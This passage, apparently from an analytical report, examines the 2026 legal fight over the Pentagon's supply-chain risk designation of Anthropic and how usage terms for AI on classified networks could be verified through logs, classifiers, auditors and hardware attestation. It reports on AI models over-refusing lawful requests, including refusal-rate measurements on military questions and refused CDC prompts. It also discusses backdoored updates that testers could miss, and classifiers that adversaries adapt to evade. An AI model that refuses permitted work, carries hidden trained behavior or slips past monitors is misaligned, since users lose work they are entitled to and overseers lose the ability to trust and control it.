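Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but according to the declaration, Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. thezvi had described classifiers that could block or flag requests. The sworn declaration is better evidence, and the government did not contest it. Anthropic engineers with clearances may work on a deployed model, but Anthropic says in its appeal brief that only the Pentagon can give them access and that the Pentagon supervises their work.

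The government's account kept changing. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. According to Anthropic's April brief, he listed ways the company could affect a model after delivery in another declaration. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the department feared a poisoned update.

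A developer could in principle poison an update by training hidden behavior into a new model, and testers could miss it because they cannot try every prompt. Any AI supplier could do this, including those that accepted "any lawful use," and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other models. Anthropic also argues that a saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet.

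A more realistic danger is that a model refuses a lawful request at a bad moment because of its training, without any action by the developer at the time. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov refuses less, and the Pentagon's tests should catch most unwanted refusals. But they cannot catch all of them, and a refusal during an air attack could lead to deaths.

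Anthropic can also decline to supply the next model. The officers would still have a working, though aging, model while the Pentagon looked for another supplier. A contract can address that risk by requiring notice and a transition period. Anthropic had offered to help with a transition and had proposed language disclaiming any veto over operations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that in June President Trump barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's approval. Such a rule directly addresses the Pentagon's stated fear and applies to every supplier.

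OpenAI may have more power over a running system than Anthropic had, because it says it controls its own safety stack. Unless the redacted parts of its contract give the Pentagon final authority, OpenAI could block a request during an operation. If the Pentagon was mainly worried about interference, it is hard to see why it accepted those terms within hours of cutting off Anthropic.

### Two laws and two cases

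Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws at once. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a 2010 act and lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology more broadly, and other agencies can also use it. Its definition covers "any person," not only an adversary, who might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Congress had in mind the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic says that, as far as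 it knows, the government had publicly used the 2018 act only once before, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia.

Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 law also entitles the company to notice and 30 days to respond, unless "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Hegseth invoked that exception in a single sentence, without explaining what was urgent. He had already ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with being unable to wait 30 days for a response.

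Challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A company that objects to an exclusion under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in Lin's trial court in San Francisco. It also challenged two orders there: Trump's order that every agency stop using its products, and Hegseth's order that no military contractor do any business with it. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

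### The first rulings

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the two orders and the designation under the 2010 law. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

The appeals court was less receptive: in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (April 8, 2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. They did not decide who was right, and they called the legal questions "novel and difficult." But they thought the harm of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war outweighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

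The judges also told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after it delivers them or their updates. At the hearing in May, two of the judges seemed more worried about the model being unpredictable than about Anthropic controlling it remotely, so proof that Anthropic has no off switch would not have settled their concerns. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

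### Judge Lin's judgment for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, holding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves, including two complaints unrelated to whether Claude is safe to run. Michael wrote that Anthropic's "risk level escalated" during the talks, partly because the company acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press," and Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric."

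The government replied that it had objected to Anthropic's refusal, not its opinions, and would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly. The timing partly supports this argument, because Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused his terms. But Lin noted that the press was already covering the dispute by then, and that the Pentagon had not mentioned a supply-chain risk before that coverage began. The Pentagon had also accepted the same restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

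On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as a sign that the security rationale was a pretext. An official who believed he was dealing with a saboteur is unlikely to have written it. The email is weaker evidence that speech was the motive, because it is also consistent with the department using the designation to get a better deal.

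Lin also found that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by barring Anthropic from federal work without notice or a chance to respond. With that chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon owed such notice to Hesai, a firm it had listed as a Chinese military company.

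Lin held that "supply chain risk" in the 2010 law means covert acts such as sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available without discussing any. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

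Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out Trump's order.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision for the Pentagon

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the law or the Constitution.

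Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," according to a Reuters story in Defense News. The danger is that a model refuses a request at a bad time, which could happen even if Anthropic has no access to it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin, she read the law to cover suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She added that the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

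Katsas is right that commanders should not have to depend on a model that may refuse at the wrong moment, and that judges are poorly placed to estimate how likely that is. But this is a reason to buy from another supplier, which everyone agreed the Pentagon could do. The words "any person" support the majority's view of who can be a supply-chain risk, but they give less support to its view of what that person must be likely to do, because the rest of the definition is mostly about sabotage and malice. The majority has to read "otherwise manipulate" broadly enough to cover a great many ordinary software restrictions.

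### What is in force

Both decisions can stand because the courts ruled on different designations. Only one of the definitions requires an adversary, so a company can meet the other without meeting that one. The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile because the courts looked at largely the same events and disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. Lin's court is bound by the Ninth Circuit's rulings, not the D.C. Circuit's, so the disagreement could last until the Supreme Court takes it up.

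| Measure against Anthropic | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Designation under the 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) | In force; the D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| Designation under the 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Not in force; Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Not in force; Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Not in force; Lin blocked it |

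The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts and subcontracts, while other agencies and private companies may buy Claude. The rules for defense contractors are less clear. The government told the D.C. Circuit that they may not use Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts. In California, it read the 2010 law less strictly and said a contractor could still use Claude to write software for a Pentagon system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Only the designation under the 2018 law remains in effect, so a cautious contractor will probably avoid Claude on Pentagon work.

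On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

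In the California case, the Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That appeal matters little after Lin's final judgment in August, and there is no public sign that the government has appealed that judgment.

### Moving classified work off Claude

On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by September 2. Constantin reports that in September, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that the move is complete.

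That is fast for a department that had only one frontier model on its classified networks in February. But the figure measures how much work moved, not whether the new models do it equally well. The Pentagon has not published what the change cost.

Contractors bore some of the harm. Trade associations told Lin's court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that had to re-engineer products containing work done with Claude. Outside defense, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Technology companies also supported Anthropic in Washington, through TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

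Anthropic had leverage only while the Pentagon was migrating away from Claude. The Pentagon could not drop Claude overnight in February, but it now has experience replacing a model, so a supplier that refuses its terms has less leverage.

### The price of holding out

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The government mostly uses the act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. No court has decided whether the act also lets the government force an AI developer to drop its usage terms or retrain a model. The threat could still have worked, because a company may sign rather than spend years finding out whether the government has that power. In court, Lin cited the threat against the government, as evidence that Hegseth considered Anthropic essential to national security.

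How much a supplier loses by refusing depends on which of the government's measures survive. Anthropic expected that if all of them stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The surviving designation does far less damage. In April, the D.C. Circuit cited evidence that the dispute had helped Anthropic, whose app had risen to second place in the App Store.

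Unlike a developer with a large commercial business, a company that depends on defense contracts cannot survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, so its lawyers will presumably advise it to sign. The penalty could also extend beyond the Pentagon, because a designation under the 2018 law can start a process in which a council of agencies excludes a supplier from the whole government.

It is harder to show that the designation changed what other developers agreed to. OpenAI signed on February 27, before the formal designation, and Google's agreement followed in April. Both companies had commercial reasons to sign anyway. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage debate about the technology's risks. These statements are good evidence of fear, but they include no example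 of a company giving up a restriction because of it.

Anthropic also still has some leverage. In April it announced Mythos, a new model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos that month, soon after the D.C. Circuit left the designation in force. A developer with a model that nobody else can match can still bargain with the government despite such a designation.

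Most suppliers are not in that position. In its petition, Anthropic warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the September decision stands, a developer has to assume that openly insisting on a restriction can help the government justify a designation, even if the developer has no access to the model after delivery. It might then accept "any lawful use" in its contract and leave its limits in the model's training. That would be worse for the Pentagon than an open prohibition, because officers would learn about the limit only when the model refused.

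## Whether a developer can verify compliance on a classified network

A developer can act on a breach of its usage terms only if it finds out about the breach. Anthropic can monitor its commercial service for breaches. In 2026 it revealed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. But when an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive that year about Claude's role in an American strike that killed an estimated 120 Iranian children, he said he did not know.

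### What Anthropic knew about Venezuela and Iran

On February 13, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) could not immediately verify the report. Two sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) said the military had used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not establish what Claude had done. The military had previously used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence.

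Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died in the raid. Whether Claude's use complied with Anthropic's contract depends on its exact role. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms also barred "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, so direct involvement in the gunfire would probably have broken them. The terms would presumably have allowed Claude to summarize intelligence for the planners.

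Anthropic would not comment on whether Claude was used in the US military raid that captured Maduro. But a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. A source in Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* said Anthropic had visibility into both classified and unclassified use.

Anthropic's court filings contradict this. In its April brief, the company said it has no "direct visibility into how the model is being used" in Pentagon operations. It also said it cannot use classifiers there, or probes, which read a model's internal activity. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed this lack of visibility among the undisputed facts.

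Perhaps the Fox source meant indirect visibility, such as what Anthropic heard from partners like Palantir. Anthropic also had a motive for each account, since in February it wanted to show that its policy had force, and in court it needed to show that it could not interfere with an operation. The court account is the better evidence because it was sworn.

Anthropic could have learned more by asking a partner, but asking was risky. At their February meeting, Amodei had to assure Hegseth that Anthropic had not raised concerns about the raid with Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Emil Michael's memo recommending the supply-chain risk designation nonetheless cited a similar episode in which Anthropic's leaders "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. Lin found that the record did not show whether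 the executive had doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's morality or legality. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. Other developers now have reason to be careful about asking a contractor how their models are being used.

The war with Iran began on February 28, a day into the Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombardment, including for "target identification." *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that runs Claude. One missile hit an elementary school in Minab, killing children. Amodei called this "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what part Claude had played. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's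 policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Amodei could say this without knowing anything about the strike, because Anthropic's weapons term requires only that a person take part in the decision. He could not check whether an officer had examined the school individually or approved it as part of a long list. A record of who approved each target and how long they spent on it would show this, but the Pentagon would hold that record. An average of one target every 86 seconds, or a thousand in a day, does not show that anyone rushed, because many officers may have worked at once on targets chosen weeks earlier. No public evidence shows that Claude selected the school.

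Other developers now face the same problem. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying in September that all of Palantir's work on the Maven targeting platform had moved off Claude months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Neither OpenAI nor xAI appears to have published an account of what its models do on Maven.

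### The checks that exist or that researchers have proposed

| Check | What it observes | Who controls it | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Each request as the model receives it | The developer, before delivery; the Pentagon tests the result | Harmless-looking parts of a forbidden project | In use |
| Classifiers | The text of requests and answers | OpenAI says it runs its own; Anthropic has no access to any on Pentagon systems | The user's purpose, and what happens to the answer | Promised by OpenAI; no published results from classified networks |
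| Usage logs | Requests, answers, accounts and times | The Pentagon and its contractors | What people or software do with the answers | Partly in use: Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt |
| Embedded engineers | The projects they help with | The Pentagon, which grants access | Projects that don't need their help | OpenAI's contract provides for them |
| Outside auditors with clearances | Whatever records the contract opens to them | Whoever appoints them | Programs they have no permission to see | Proposed |
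| Inspectors general | Documents and testimony | The government | Subjects they do not choose, or may not investigate | In place, but not designed for usage terms |
| Whistleblowers | What they notice at work | Nobody | Breaches that nobody recognizes or dares to report | Some legal protection |
| Hardware attestation and confidential computing | Which software a chip is running | The chip's maker and whoever runs the checks | What a request is for | On sale; proposed for checking how people use models |

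### Why a single request reveals so little

The same request can serve a permitted project or a forbidden one. An analyst working on Brad Carson's question about Tulsa might never put it to a model. The analyst might instead ask the model to tidy a spreadsheet of addresses on Monday, write code that matches two lists by phone number on Tuesday, and summarize four travel records on Wednesday. An accountant could send the same three requests. The names emerge only when the analyst runs the code, which happens outside the model. The analyst need not be hiding anything, because people ordinarily divide work between a model and other software this way.

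Weapons raise the same difficulty. Suppose a program sends a model an aerial photograph and the question "Is this vehicle a tank?" The answer might go into an intelligence report, to an officer who approves strikes, or straight to an armed drone. The request and the answer are identical in each case, so to tell the cases apart, a reviewer needs information that isn't in the text: which program sent the photograph and what that program is connected to.

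### How often models refuse military questions

Refusal training is the most common safeguard and the only one with published measurements on military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 31 public models and three military ones. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military and wants them never to refuse a legitimate question. US Army veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 test questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't," and another model then sorted the matches into refusals, evasive answers and cases where the tested model lacked the information.

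DeepSeek R1 refused the fewest questions, at 25.8 percent, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most, at 98.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.6 percent. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 percent and evaded another 12.8 percent. Even a model that EdgeRunner had adapted for military use refused about a third.

These numbers do not measure how often models refuse soldiers' requests in general, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal. The public models are also older than the ones now on sale, and are not the versions that developers adapt for the Pentagon. The sorting seems reliable, since three judge models agreed at least 98.6 percent of the time, but the researchers had not yet compared the judges with human labels.

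The results give a developer little reason to rely on refusals for enforcement. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 percent of the questions with reasoning off and 83.3 percent of the same questions with it on. Models also tend to refuse when a subject sounds dangerous, so they may refuse a question about terrorist tactics that a soldier needs answered to protect a base, yet comply with a request to match two lists of phone numbers. A developer could train a model on the definitions in its contract, but the model would still have to judge from the request alone. A developer that cannot read the logs also never learns that the model refused.

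### Classifiers and false alarms

OpenAI says that running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It has not published any results, and the public part of its contract does not show whether an alert would reach OpenAI's staff outside the classified network.

No developer appears to have published the accuracy of a classifier for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The closest figures are for classifiers meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction, chiefly chemical ones. Anthropic tested these in early 2025 on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around its model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and increased refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

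A classifier for surveillance would probably do worse, because a list of travelers is harmful only because of who wants it and why, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them. People who want to avoid detection can also adapt, so tests on ordinary traffic overstate how many of them a classifier would catch.

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a classified network handles a million requests a day and that 10 of them violate the contract. Suppose also that the classifier detects 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted requests. Each day it would catch about 10 violations (0.99 × 10) and flag about 1,000 permitted requests (0.001 × 999,990), so only about one alert in a hundred would be an actual violation.

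Someone has to read every alert, which at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, or a full day's work for 10 or 11 people. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.38 percent of permitted requests, the figure from Anthropic's test, the network would need about 40 reviewers. Each would need a clearance. Many alerts would take longer than five minutes because the reviewer would have to read earlier requests to understand the flagged one.

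Checking whether violations are happening takes less work than blocking each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers how countries could check one another's compliance with an AI treaty, proposes passing all of a data center's requests and answers through a classifier. The classifier could miss many violations and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many requests and catching one of them would be enough.

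In the example above, the reviewers could raise the threshold for an alert so that the classifier catches only half of the violations but wrongly flags just one permitted request in 100,000. They would then get about 5 real alerts and 10 false ones a day, which one person could read in 75 minutes. If misses were independent, the chance of missing all 10 violations in a day would be 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. The real chance would be higher, since a classifier that misses one request will probably miss others like it, but a forbidden project that lasted for weeks would still be hard to overlook.

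### What logs could show

A good log records each request's sender and program, the model's answer, and the account's earlier requests. A reviewer with the whole log could connect requests an analyst made over three days, which a classifier that scores one request at a time would treat separately.

Logs are especially good at exposing large-scale surveillance. Suppose the Army unit that wants a location profile of every resident in a city of a million sends the model one request per resident over a month. If the network handles 30 million requests that month, one in 30 belongs to the project. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 33 of them, all with the same wording, and a reviewer would notice the pattern without any classifier. If someone made just one improper search that month, the same sample would have one chance in 30,000 of including it. The main weakness of logs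 is that the unit could have the model write the profiling software once and then run it without the model, in which case the log would contain a few requests for code.

The Pentagon and its contractors hold the logs of classified use, including the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor.

### People inside the network

An embedded engineer can learn things that logs don't record, such as whether a program's output goes to an analyst or to a weapon. But the Pentagon decides which projects embedded engineers see, and the engineers are not allowed to share classified details with colleagues who lack clearances. An engineer who saw a violation might therefore be unable to explain it to the executives who decide whether to end the contract.

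Before a developer's reviewers can see classified material, a government agency has to sponsor the company for a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months. Each reviewer then needs a personal clearance and a work-related reason to see the material. The most sensitive programs have their own access lists, so a reviewer with a top-secret clearance could still be unable to read some alerts.

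Three groups could plausibly review compliance. The developer's own cleared employees know the model best, but they work for a company that wants to keep its customer. Federally funded research centers, such as those run by RAND and MITRE, already do classified work under rules meant to limit conflicts of interest, though they depend on government money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviews classified weapons programs and is independent of the Pentagon, but it usually reports months after the event. A research center could sensibly read the daily alerts, and the Accountability Office could check its work once a year. Heidy Khlaaf has called for independent assessments, but none of the published contract language from 2026 gives an outside auditor any access.

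The Pentagon's inspector general already has staff with clearances and the power to obtain records. The office examines how officials manage contracts, so it could check whether they follow a supplier's terms. But it chooses its own subjects, reports to the secretary and Congress rather than to the supplier, and must stop some sensitive inquiries if the secretary orders it.

A whistleblower may be the only source of information about a violation that leaves no clear record. Federal law protects defense contractors' employees who report certain wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract and violations of laws related to one. They can go to Congress, an inspector general or the managers at their own company who handle misconduct. Separate rules cover intelligence work. None of these rules allows an employee to give classified information to a journalist or to a manager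 who lacks a clearance.

What a whistleblower can report also depends on the contract. If the contract has a fixed prohibition on building profiles from purchased data, an engineer who sees analysts doing so can report a breach. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the engineer would have to argue that the profiles were illegal, and Pentagon lawyers and their critics disagree about that.

### Attestation and confidential computing

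Hardware attestation lets someone outside a data center check which software a chip is running. The chip's maker installs a secret key in it. When the chip loads a model and its safeguards, it calculates a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files. The chip then signs the fingerprint with the key. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it delivered. Confidential computing adds encryption, so even the machine's operators cannot read or change the data while the chip processes it.

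Nvidia sells AI chips with both features, though there is no public sign that the Pentagon uses them to check usage terms. Trope worries that the military might retrain a reconnaissance system to pick targets. The features would be most useful against this danger, because retraining changes the model's weights and the fingerprint would no longer match. The check would work only on machines covered by the contract, and someone would have to carry the signed fingerprints out of the classified network through an approved channel.

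Researchers have suggested ways to extend this to how people use a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue signed receipts for their work, which could prove that safeguards against a particular use, such as military use, were in place. In a Pentagon contract, receipts could show that every request passed through the agreed classifier, but not that the classifier judged any request correctly.

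The rule also has to be measurable. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) work for rules that people can express as properties of models, data and code. A ban on training a model with strike footage qualifies, but someone would first have to turn a ban on mass surveillance into something measurable, such as a limit on how many people's purchased records one account may search. The methods apply to large-scale AI, and the paper cautions that a small model may be enough for a narrow military task.

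Attestation depends on both sides trusting the chip. The Pentagon and an American developer might both trust an Nvidia chip, but rival countries might not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides trust. The record would be raw evidence, and others would have to decide whether the work was allowed.

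*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more speculative device that would detect a military use, such as flying a drone, and lock itself. The Pentagon would almost certainly not install one in its own systems, because it would create the remote veto that officials accused Anthropic of wanting.

### What a contract would have to include

To make verification possible, a contract would need, at a minimum, a prohibition specific enough for a reviewer to check against a log, such as "no profiles of people in the United States built from purchased data" rather than "no unconstrained monitoring." The contract would also have to require a log of every request and answer, the account that made the request, and the program that receives the output. The Pentagon would have to keep the log long enough, perhaps a year, for reviewers to connect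 requests made months apart.

Reviewers from outside the unit under review would need access to the log, including the parts from the most sensitive programs. The developer would need a regular unclassified report giving the number of alerts reviewed, the number of violations confirmed, and whether the Pentagon had kept any part of the network from the reviewers. It would also need notice when the military retrained the model or connected it to a new system. The contract would have to specify what happens after a confirmed violation. The Pentagon might get 30 days to correct it, after which the developer could refuse to supply newer models.

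This monitoring would put secrets at considerable risk. A central log of the military's questions would reveal what the military is worried about and what it doesn't know, so foreign spies would badly want a copy. Each additional reviewer might also leak information. Even in the unclassified report, a sudden rise in alerts might hint at an operation. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by reporting only twice a year, but the developer would then learn of a violation months late.

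How much review slows the work depends on when it happens. A reviewer who reads the log the next day does not delay any requests. Next-day review suits surveillance, where a project usually lasts for weeks, but it comes too late to prevent a strike. For weapons, the contract would have to rely mostly on testing before deployment and on a record of who approved each target. Setting up the system would take longer than running it, because clearing a new group of reviewers could take more than a year. The reviewers would also need to retest the classifier whenever a new model changed the form of its answers. That conflicts with Hegseth's aim of deploying models within 30 days of their release, unless the contract lets the Pentagon deploy first and finish the tests afterwards.

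The Pentagon would probably object that the supplier was gaining influence over operations. When the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design to block work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But reviewers can read a log without being able to change the model or block a request. The US government already asks foreign buyers of some sensitive goods to accept inspections on a similar principle. Claude Gov's monitor was also read-only, and the Pentagon could have made it a basic means of verification by letting a cleared outsider read its scores and the prompts it scored.

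## What the record of export controls shows about end-use promises

The US government routinely allows sensitive goods to be exported on the condition that the buyer uses them only for agreed purposes. The Pentagon refused a similar condition from Anthropic. Government auditors have published a good deal about how often inspectors check on foreign buyers, what they find and what they tend to miss. Nobody has published anything similar about AI models on classified networks, so export controls are one of the few sources of evidence on how reliable buyers' promises are.

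### How a promise about use becomes enforceable

A precision machine tool that can make either car parts or missile parts is a dual-use item. An American company that wants to sell one to a factory abroad may need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau can attach conditions to the license, such as a ban on resale or on military production. The buyer may also have to sign an end-user statement that names the user and the purpose.

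An official may visit the buyer's factory before shipment to confirm that it is a real business, and another may visit after delivery to see whether the tool is there and being used as promised. The Commerce Department calls both visits end-use checks. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General that concerns Russia and Belarus, explains the procedure. A specialist picks risky transactions from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports, then notifies the company or its government. After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had no office at its address. A buyer rated unfavorable or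 unverified should go on a watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of later license applications.

Anyone who conspires to break the export-control law faces up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 65 convictions of people and companies in fiscal year 2025. These include convictions for smuggling guns to Mexico and selling a machine tool to Russia, so the total does not measure how often buyers break promises about use. The largest penalties fall on sellers, whom American authorities can reach more easily. In February 2026, for example, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company. A foreign buyer that breaks its promise mostly risks losing access to American goods.

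### Three inspection programs

Commerce's checks cover dual-use goods. The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers weapons that companies sell abroad under State licenses, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry program covers weapons that the US government transfers to other governments. The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes how Golden Sentry works. Military staff at US embassies make at least one routine check each quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For the most sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night vision devices, they inspect the storage site every year and count the items by serial number.

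| Program | Latest activity | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce end-use checks | 1,840 checks in 73 countries, fiscal 2025; all but 54 took place after shipment | 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, out of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022–23 |
| Blue Lantern (State) | More than 390 checks begun in 82 countries and more than 350 closed, fiscal 2025 | 27 percent of closed checks unfavorable |
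| Golden Sentry (Pentagon) | Quarterly routine checks; yearly counts of the most sensitive items | 158 possible violations on file, February 2025 |

The Blue Lantern figures come from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the State Department's annual report. In fiscal 2024, more than a third of closed cases were unfavorable. Officials aim these checks at suspicious transactions, so a failure rate of 20 or 30 percent does not mean that the same share of all buyers cheat.

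Commerce processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so its 1,840 checks amount to roughly six for every 100 applications. It probably checked a smaller share of licensed shipments, because some checks concern goods that needed no license, and a single license can cover several shipments.

Checks cover a much smaller share of all exports. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 642 post-shipment checks on 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one in 14,600. The bureau objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, arguing that most exports are outside its jurisdiction and that farm produce, for example, doesn't need to be inspected for national security reasons. That objection is fair, so the figure of six in 100 is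 more useful.

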